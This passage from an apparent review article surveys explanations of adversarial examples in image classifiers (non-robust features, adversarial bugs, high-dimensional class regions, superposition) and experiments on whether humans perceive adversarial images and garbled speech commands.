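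They also analysed a simple mathematical case with normally distributed measurements for each class. Suppose, for example, that pandas average +1 on one measurement and gibbons average −1, with a standard deviation of 1. On a second, independent measurement, pandas average +0.1 and gibbons −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second measurement distinguishes the classes better despite its smaller values, because their averages are four standard deviations apart on it and only two apart on the first. The most accurate classifier multiplies each measurement by its average for pandas divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical panda scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.13 makes the score negative, which changes the classification to gibbon. The first measurement would have to fall by more than 5 to have the same effect.

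The attacker's limit counts a change of 0.13 the same in either measurement, but relative to how much each measurement varies in the data, that change is trivial for one and large for the other. Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability in their model to this mismatch. They show that adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the measurements varied more than they do, which reduces its reliance on the fragile one.

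### Training on altered pictures

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10's training images. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image *x*, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same numbers as *x* in the network's last layer before the final scores. They then gave the new image the label of *x*. Its other features came from the unrelated image and so had no connection with the label.

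They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks. It did well on the original test images and resisted some attacks. When they built the images from an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the two clean accuracies as 85.4% and 82.3%, so the choice of training set affected robustness far more than accuracy.

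The robustness was limited, however. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% at the usual limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their analysis suggests that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. The experiment therefore shows that changing the data can make a network somewhat more robust, but not that the data account for most of the problem.

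In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the non-robust features and made the features people can see useless or misleading. For each training image, a program chose a wrong label and searched for a small change that made an ordinary network give that label. The altered image then went into a new training set under the wrong label. To a person, the new set looks like mislabeled photographs, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

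The experiment used two versions of the wrong labels. In one, the label was random, so the visible animal gave no clue to it. In the other, every class had a fixed substitute, so all dogs might be labelled "cat" and all cats "deer". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
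|---|---|---|
| Original photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs with fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine classes. The fixed labels are the harder test. With random labels, the search may have added a little visible evidence for the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. With fixed labels, a network that learned from the visible animals would call every ordinary dog a cat and score below chance. The network scored 43.7%, so it learned enough from the faint changes to overcome a visible cue that was always wrong.

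The result also addresses a loophole in the definitions. A feature could count as useful and non-robust if it combined a robust cue, such as the shape of an ear, with a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. An attacker could then reverse the feature's total value by changing only the pattern. But a network that learned only such unrelated patterns from the altered images would have failed on ordinary photographs.

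If the fragile patterns are in the data, networks trained separately should learn many of the same ones, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues had made the images with fixed wrong labels by attacking a network called ResNet-50, and they trained five other network designs on them. When these designs were trained normally instead, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the ones that had learned most from the mislabeled images. This is what the explanation predicts, though five designs is a small sample. It also fits the early finding by Szegedy's team that networks trained on separate sets of images can make the same mistakes.

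### How real the patterns are

A pattern that predicts the label could be a fragment of something people recognise or a quirk of how the photographs were collected. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many are fragments, such as part of a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained networks on altered images with fixed wrong labels, so that the networks should rely on fragile, non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only visible, robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance, and probably worse.

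The networks scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the nine ImageNet classes, about twice the chance level, and between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance. Springer and colleagues conclude that fragile features are often entangled with ones people can interpret. But their argument assumes that the rebuilt test images contained no non-robust features of their own, an assumption Crawford's team later disputed.

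Li and colleagues asked whether the patterns are useful for anything besides predicting labels. Networks can also learn from pictures without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise when two altered pictures come from the same original, while a diffusion model learns to remove noise. To see what such a network has learned, researchers keep it fixed and train a simple linear classifier on its internal numbers.

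Li's team trained networks with each of these methods on images with only robust or only non-robust features, and compared each network's accuracy with the same method's accuracy on ordinary photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, learning with labels reached 88.0% of its usual accuracy from robust features and 64.5% from non-robust ones. For diffusion models, the figures were 86.1% and 14.1%. For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, they were 79.1% and 43.3%. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods.

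Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning, rather than real features. Their results are good evidence that these patterns are less generally useful than visible ones. But the earlier finding still holds, because the patterns did predict the correct labels of ordinary photographs. Their poor transfer might also have an explanation that is less damaging to that finding. The researchers had extracted the patterns from a network trained with labels, so the images contained the patterns that such a network uses. A network that learns by removing noise is unlikely to preserve faint patterns unless they help with that task, and it may have fragile patterns of its own.

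### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples seem to involve no useful feature. Preetum Nakkiran searched for changes to images that would mislead one network but not others trained in the same way. When he labeled the changed images with the first network's wrong answers and trained a network on them, it did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say that their explanation doesn't rule out other causes. Researchers still disagree about how many adversarial examples each cause accounts for.

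Crawford and colleagues call examples that don't add or remove features of the data "adversarial bugs", and treat them as blind spots in one set of parameters. They altered CIFAR-10 test images with a limit of 16/255, twice the usual one, making one group with ordinary projected gradient descent and another with a search like Nakkiran's. They then applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training, and retested it.

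| How the search altered the images | Still given the attacker's label | Given the original label again |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Attack designed not to mislead other networks | 3.9% | 85.7% |

If a change adds a pattern the network associates with cats, it should still mislead the network after a slight rotation, because the network learned to recognise cats at slightly different angles. Most of the standard examples still worked when rotated, but the ones that did not transfer to other networks depended on such a precise arrangement of pixels that almost any disturbance ruined them.

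These were two extreme groups, so they don't show how often an ordinary attack finds a bug. To estimate that, Crawford's team trained four more copies of each network from different random starting values. They measured how much an altered image changed the copies' average output, and divided this by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies respond as if the object had changed, while a result near 0 means the alteration affects only the network under attack.

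When the attacker could make only small changes, a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples were bugs, but when larger changes were allowed, most of the successful examples changed features that the copies also used. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and attacks began to change their features substantially only when the limit reached about 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Another training method, which looks for parameters that can shift slightly without raising the loss much, protected networks against bugs in particular.

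Crawford and colleagues point out that the division isn't sharp, and many examples may involve both causes. Their measure also assumes that copies of a network learn the same features. If one network had learned a useful pattern that its copies missed, an attack on that pattern would look like a bug. Still, the distinction matters for interpreting a single failure. A bug is evidence about one set of parameters, and training the network again from a different starting point would probably remove that mistake and introduce others. An example that misleads all the copies is better evidence about what this kind of network learns from this kind of data.

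### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for a class *c*, and define it as every possible image *x* for which *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9, where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to *c*. For "cat", the set includes photographs of cats and any other image the network confidently labels a cat.

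With its 3,072 pixel values, a CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. To sample the "cat" region, the researchers start with random static and follow the gradient until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9. They repeat this from many different starting images and measure how the finished images spread out. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the variances of the sample along perpendicular directions, its participation ratio is

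(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*₃₀₇₂)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + … + *λ*₃₀₇₂²)

The participation ratio measures how many directions a set of images effectively varies in. It is the square of the sum of the variances in each direction, divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio is 3,072 if the images vary equally in all 3,072 directions and 1 if they all lie along a single line. If one direction has a variance of 9, another has 1 and the rest have none, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, so directions with little variation add little to it.

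For an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. Another measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

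The researchers also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a written description. They searched for pictures that scored about twice as high for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" as real photographs usually score for a simple caption. As a control, they used a string of random letters as the description. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for the real descriptions and about the same for the random letters, and all the pictures looked like static. The high ratio therefore doesn't depend on what the words mean.

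Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region spread over so many dimensions must pass close to almost every image, including photographs of other things. They illustrate this with randomly placed ellipsoids. Each dimension in which an ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072. But that is still a distance of about 7, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.74. The illustration therefore explains why more dimensions bring the region closer, but not why it should be as close as real adversarial examples are.

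If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions that lie farther from a random image. Both held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust had participation ratios of around 250, still far above the figure for photographs. In those networks, searches that started from static produced recognisable pictures for some of the classes with the lowest ratios, including a deer, a dog and a horse.

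Starting the search from static probably inflates the measured dimension. Static varies equally in every direction, so a large collection of static images has a participation ratio of about 3,072 before the search begins. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, each finished image is still almost the same static, and the ratio can hardly fall. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mostly reflect how little the search had to change the images. Searches that started from photographs would finish near photographs and could give a much lower ratio for the same network.

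Salvatore's team repeated the distance measurements starting from photographs instead of static. The distances were slightly shorter, and the two sets were strongly correlated across networks. This supports the finding that the regions are close to photographs as well as to static, but it doesn't check the regions' dimension. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes only a collection of photographs, while people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or in a photograph covered with faint static.

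The correlations also support a causal claim less strongly than they seem to. If finished images stay close to the static they started from, dimension and distance partly measure the same thing, and a network with a short distance to another class's region is vulnerable almost by definition. Adversarial training could also lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A better test would be to train networks specifically to have lower-dimensional regions and see whether they became more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

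The gibberish result is striking even if the dimension is inflated, because it shows that a network can give a high score to an input with no recognisable content. Like the images that Nguyen's team evolved, it suggests that a network can separate its classes without learning to reject noise.

### Features that share the same units

Another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with two units can represent two features as directions at right angles to each other. With three features, some of the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that it might make networks vulnerable to small changes in their input.

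If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, with every direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

*aⱼ* + sum over all other features *i* of *aᵢ* (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*)

Interference from many weakly active features can add up to a false reading of another feature. Suppose that each of 50 unrelated features overlaps with "gibbon fur" enough to add 0.1 to its reading when fully active, and that readings below 0.2 have no effect. An ordinary photograph might fully activate one of the 50, adding only 0.1. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is enough for the network to detect gibbon fur. The change looks like noise to a person because it consists of faint traces of 50 unrelated things.

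Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and reconstruct them. The less often each feature occurred, the more features the networks packed in and the more vulnerable they generally became, except that vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both the packing and the vulnerability.

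*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. In its artificial task, each input was a piece of evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recalculate the correct answer after any change. They forced the network to pass its information through fewer units than there were classes. They then calculated the most damaging change from the overlaps between classes, and projected gradient descent found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When there were as many units as classes, the network kept the classes separate, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

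The task also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks that started from different random values arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When the researchers made certain classes' inputs tend to occur together, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. The data can cause separate networks to share weaknesses by influencing how they store features as well as which features they learn.

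The evidence is less clear for real photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer, but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. If overlap in that layer were the main cause of vulnerability, widening it should have made the networks noticeably more robust. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment doesn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition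 is enough to cause vulnerability, which leaves open the possibility of other causes.

Researchers cannot yet turn superposition up or down directly in a large network, and they can only measure it indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. These descriptions were more accurate for robust ImageNet networks than for ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, adversarial images also activated 2.8 times as many of the listed features as ordinary images did. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which estimated the number of features in another way, found that adversarial training increased it when the task was simple for the size of the network and reduced it when the task was demanding.

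Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi trained small networks to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary networks kept every feature at two of them. This fits the idea that adversarial training frees space by discarding fragile features, but the experiment's design made the result hard to avoid. At a typical setting, the attacker could change an input by about 1.3 in total, while no weak feature was larger than 0.2. Elimadi also chose settings at which adversarial training was already known to make networks drop more features.

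The two accounts agree about much of this evidence but differ over what the network gets wrong. Ilyas and colleagues think it relies on patterns that are wrong from a person's point of view, so it would remain vulnerable however much room it had to store them. If superposition is the cause, the same feature can be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. A network might then detect ears, fur and muzzles much as people do, and still label a picture "gibbon" because a faint mixture of unrelated features added up to the same signal as a gibbon. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled pictures in this way, suggesting that the faint changes taught the new network to recognise ordinary photographs because they were mixtures of individually useful features.

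## Whether people are misled by the same images and sounds

Several explanations of why small changes mislead networks imply that the changes contain faint traces of things people can recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, people should respond to them a little too. Researchers can't compute a gradient for a human brain, so they design images to mislead networks and then test whether the images also mislead people.

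### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such images mislead people, using 38 participants and three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph so that ten networks would mistake it for the other class in its pair, because images that mislead many networks are more likely to mislead another. They also added a blur to each network, roughly matching the eye's, so that the alterations couldn't rely on details people can't see. Pixel values could change by up to 32 of 255 levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The changes were visible, but people with enough time generally still recognised the original object.

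Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", so guessing would be right half the time. People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. Any visible disturbance can make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also wanted to know whether the changes biased people towards the class that the attack had aimed for.

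They first turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of disturbance the same but almost removed its effect on networks. It altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks that weren't used in the search. People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Not everyone showed this difference; with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did.

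In another control, neither answer was correct. Participants might see a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the changes only made pictures harder to recognise, the answers should have split evenly. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the attacker's label more than half the time, which is evidence that the changes biased their answers towards that label.

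The upside-down control has a weakness, because a change that lines up with the photograph may hide an important part of the animal that stays visible when the change is upside down. When Veerabadran's team repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the change the right way up and 8.9% with it upside down. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from hidden details. The aeroplane test avoids this problem, since an aeroplane has no cat or dog features to hide.

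### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Online participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and answered questions such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" They couldn't answer from the object itself, since it was the same in both versions. Random guesses would match the networks' output half the time.

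| How the two versions differed | Participants | Choices that matched the networks' preference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | 389 | 53–55% |
| A picture of something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture with that change mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
| A picture of something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture altered towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

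Each of these tests also used other classes, such as dogs and bottles. In the comparison of two cats, people may simply have preferred the sharper picture. Mirroring preserves the overall properties of the change, but one version could still look more distorted. The cat and truck test is the most convincing, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on which class the question named. The question is odd, though. One photograph showed an omelette, and it isn't obvious what makes one omelette look more like a cat than another.

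With changes of only 2 levels, about the size of the panda change, people's answers matched the attack on 52% of trials in the cat and truck test. The answers of a network that had not helped make the images matched on 85.3%. Hundreds of people gave 96 answers each, so their two-point lead over the 50% expected from guessing is unlikely to be chance, but it is tiny. If people either respond to the change or guess, a score of 52% means that the change decided about 4% of their answers, since half of the other 96% would match by luck. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

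People therefore seem to respond to some of the patterns that mislead networks, but what the picture plainly shows influences them far more. The type of network used to make the changes also matters. In another experiment, 396 people chose between changes made with convolutional networks, which build their answer from small neighbouring patches, and changes made with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. They more often chose the self-attention version as the better example of the class the attacker was aiming for. Those changes tended to follow edges in the picture, although edge strength predicted people's choices only weakly.

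### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly used images that look odd to anyone, including the patterns that Nguyen's team had evolved to get confident labels from AlexNet. In seven of eight online experiments, they told participants that a machine had labeled the images and asked them to guess its labels. In the remaining one, they asked "What is this?" They recruited 200 people for each experiment except the one with three-dimensional objects, for which they recruited 400.

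They mainly reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant matched it.

| Images and choices | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bred patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
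| Bred patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Bred patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Bred patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: pick one of eight to fit a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine possible wrong digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
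| Objects with misleading surface textures: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The same answers in the tests with 48 labels can support opposite conclusions. Guessing would match the machine on an average of one image out of 48, so participants who matched it on two or more counted as beating chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants guessing at random would pass by this rule. About 90% actually passed, so people clearly did better than guessing. But the average participant matched the machine on only about five images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on 24 or more.

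Agreement also varied between images. One pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looked like one, and people usually named it correctly. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than guessing. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people often used a colour or a curve to rule out unsuitable labels, without seeing the object in the machine's label.

To test this, they showed ten of the patterns to 200 people and offered four labels for each. Half chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. For the other half, the researchers picked three alternatives that shared something visible with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the machine called a volcano, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% that guessing would give.

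The researchers' choice of alternatives made it hard for the machine's label to be people's top choice. But the network also scored those alternatives, along with the rest of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and was still more than 99% confident in its label. To people, the pattern suggested several objects equally well.

The choice of image mattered just as much. For the same ten labels, Dujmović's team picked the bred image that people had judged most like the named object and the one they had judged least like it. Networks were equally confident about both, but people agreed with the machine much more often than chance on the first set and less often than chance on the second. The team also used gradients to make images that looked like static. When people had to pick which of three images matched a label, they did no better than guessing on any image. People had done better on Zhou and Firestone's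 static images, but those often contained a small object-like shape near the centre.

Dujmović and colleagues also tested 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled the same way, again offering people alternative labels that fitted the picture. People chose the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing. An image that misleads many networks may do so only because of something those networks have in common.

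Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggested that people's eyes might be unable to pick up such a faint change. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes after changes that people see easily, such as a different colour or an unusual pose. Zhou and Firestone also point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list can't express that distinction, and the participants couldn't either.

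### Speech that people could use but not write down

Although forced choices can overstate agreement between people and machines, asking people to describe what they perceive can understate it. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues garbled computer-generated voice commands by removing sound features that a speech-recognition program didn't use. The program could still follow the commands, but none of the listeners could transcribe them, and the researchers concluded that people couldn't understand them.

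Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made new clips in the same way and gave people easier tasks. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and kept the roughly 77% who passed checks on their attention and sound equipment. Every task had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
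| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the choices hidden until the clip has finished | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

Playing a clip backwards keeps its length, loudness and mix of frequencies, so people must have noticed something speech-like in the forward version. To finish a phrase, they had to catch at least a word or two. Hiding the choices until the end tested whether seeing a word such as "medicine" had helped them hear the rest of the phrase. Hiding them made no real difference. People who played the clip only once were right 69.8% of the time.

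The arithmetic problems are the hardest test because every word affects the answer. Someone who had heard only "minus" might still do better than chance by picking the smaller number, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the problems where this strategy would give the wrong answer. People got 67.8% of those right.

Lepori and Firestone conclude that listeners could understand whole messages. That is true of some messages, but the listeners' average of 64.6% on the sums is what people would score if they understood about 29% of them and guessed the rest. Listeners also knew they would hear two digits and either "plus" or "minus". For the missing-word tasks, the researchers picked the 20 phrases that earlier participants had most easily recognised as speech.

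They argue more broadly for sensitive tests, which can detect knowledge that people have but can't easily report. They cite patients with damage to the brain's visual areas who can't describe a line in front of them but can say whether it is horizontal or vertical when they have to choose. Researchers can read a network's output directly, while a person's description leaves out much of what the person has perceived. Researchers who rely on descriptions when comparing people with networks may therefore mistake a difference in reporting for a difference in perception.

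This also matters in practice because someone who hears a strange, speech-like noise near a phone might switch the phone off, even without knowing what the command was. But people can't notice every attack. Lepori and Firestone mention commands at frequencies too high for anyone to hear.

Sensitive tests can also strengthen the case that people and machines differ. If people still fail when the task is easy, researchers can be more confident that they aren't picking up the information. For example, people couldn't match the static images Dujmović's team made to labels, even with only three labels to choose from.

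### Small changes that do alter what people see

The changes in these experiments were mostly made by attacking ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared them with changes made by attacking adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose from nine animal classes, such as "dog", "frog" and "crab". The networks chose from the same nine classes. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

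The researchers limited each change to a Euclidean distance of 30. Two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people recognising a picture. Spread evenly, a change of that size would shift each pixel value by about 20 of 255 levels, so these changes are much larger than the change to the panda image.

Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were made with a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same limit, had almost no effect, so the network-based changes were a much more efficient way to change people's answers. People still needed about twice as large a change as a second robust network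 did for the same effect.

Whether these people were misled depends on what the altered picture shows. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. But attacks on robust networks tend to add recognisable parts of another animal, and if a dog picture now looks more like a fish, "fish" may be a reasonable answer. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, which suggests people weren't just making hasty mistakes. The same problem arose with Tramèr's altered digits, where a change within the permitted limit could turn a 3 into a 5. Gaziv's results are stronger evidence that robust networks use features people also use than that people share the odd mistakes of ordinary networks.

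Studies of the brain support a limited version of this conclusion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used scans of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and reports that models based on robust networks responded to small image changes in a brain-like way, while models based on ordinary ones did not. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine adversarially trained networks with visual areas in monkeys' brains. The networks' average similarity to the monkeys' brains was 0.27, slightly lower than for other networks, while their average similarity to each other was 0.69. These findings are compatible, because a network might respond to small changes to one picture much as a brain does but still organise the full range of pictures quite differently.

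### Inputs that a network treats as the same

An attack usually makes a small change to an input to alter a network's answer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, instead looked for large changes that barely affect a network's internal response. Metamers are physically different inputs that produce the same response in a system, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour to a person. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same internal numbers in a network as a natural picture or sound.

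To make one, a program runs a photograph through a network and records the numbers at a chosen stage. It then starts from random noise and uses the gradient to change the noise until it produces nearly the same numbers at that stage. The later stages depend only on those numbers, so the network's label will match too. Earlier stages can still differ, because the network may discard some of the differences between the two pictures before the chosen stage.

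Feather and colleagues then asked people to name what they saw or heard. They didn't ask whether the metamer and the original looked the same, because a network trained only to name objects needn't preserve every detail a person can see. If the network discards only the details that people ignore when they name an object, a metamer of a dog should still look like a dog, though not necessarily the same one.

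In the picture test, 22 people sorted metamers from five standard networks into 16 classes, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In a second experiment, 21 people saw metamers from five networks trained on larger collections of pictures. People could often recognise metamers from early stages, but those from the last stages looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The networks still recognised these late-stage metamers as well as the original photographs. Results were similar for speech, where 20 people listened to clips and tried to identify the middle word from a list of 793.

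This is the kind of over-invariance that Jacobsen's team had demonstrated by running a network in reverse. Feather's method works on ordinary networks and shows the stage at which the difference from people appears. Starting from noise probably makes the metamers look noisier, so the experiment doesn't show what a typical one looks like. But even one unrecognisable metamer shows that the network is insensitive to something that matters to people.

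Some changes to a network's design or training made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images or sounds in every model tested. A network's resistance to attacks didn't reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were, so the two tests measure different things. Other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers, and when they failed, people usually did too. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than required by the task.

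### Making the comparison fair

Researchers design nearly all adversarial examples against networks and then show them to people, which gives people an advantage. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, describe how a similar imbalance affected research on cropped photographs. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognise them. At the step where recognition failed, the share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 0.71, compared with 0.14 for machines on the same crops. Ullman's team concluded that people use features critical for recognition that the machines lacked.

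But people's answers had determined where the cropping stopped. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure with a network's answers deciding which crops to keep, and the probability it gave the correct label fell by 0.99 at the critical step. Both people and the network could recognise an object from a small part of it and then fail when that part got slightly smaller, but they needed different parts. Attacks on people would ideally use a similar search guided by people's answers. *MAME* describes a method of this kind for finding human metamers.

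People and networks also need comparable sets of answers to choose from. A network that picks from 1,000 labels faces a different task from a person who picks from two, as the volcano experiment showed. Gaziv's team therefore gave people and networks the same nine classes. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests networks on distorted images, took a similar approach with 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

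People and a network may do a task differently even when they get similar scores under the same conditions. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline, and it was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88.39% for people. Its accuracy dropped almost to chance when the lines had a different thickness or colour, which suggests that it did not follow the line round the way people are thought to. Another network could only look at patches of 33 × 33 pixels but still scored close to 90%, partly by spotting loose ends of short lines.

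Viewing time is harder to match, since a network has no equivalent of a longer look. Elsayed's team showed pictures very briefly, partly because brief exposure is thought to limit feedback between brain areas, which would make people process a picture more like a network that works through it in a single pass. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested whether brief viewing makes people's mistakes more like those of networks. They showed people photographs from eight classes, some with added noise or blur, for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, and compared their answers with those of ten networks.

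The comparison used error consistency, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same image, beyond what their overall accuracy would lead one to expect:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person and a network each classify 80% of the images correctly, by chance they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. A *κ* of 0.4 would mean an observed agreement of about 81%.

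If brief viewing made people more like networks, *κ* should have peaked at some short viewing time. It never rose above 0.4, the level already found with longer viewing. Klein and colleagues conclude that the differences between people and networks begin early in visual processing, and don't come only from later reasoning about the picture. This makes it less likely that people resist adversarial images only because they normally have time for a longer look. The study didn't use adversarial images, however, so it doesn't overturn the finding that such images can bias people at a glance.

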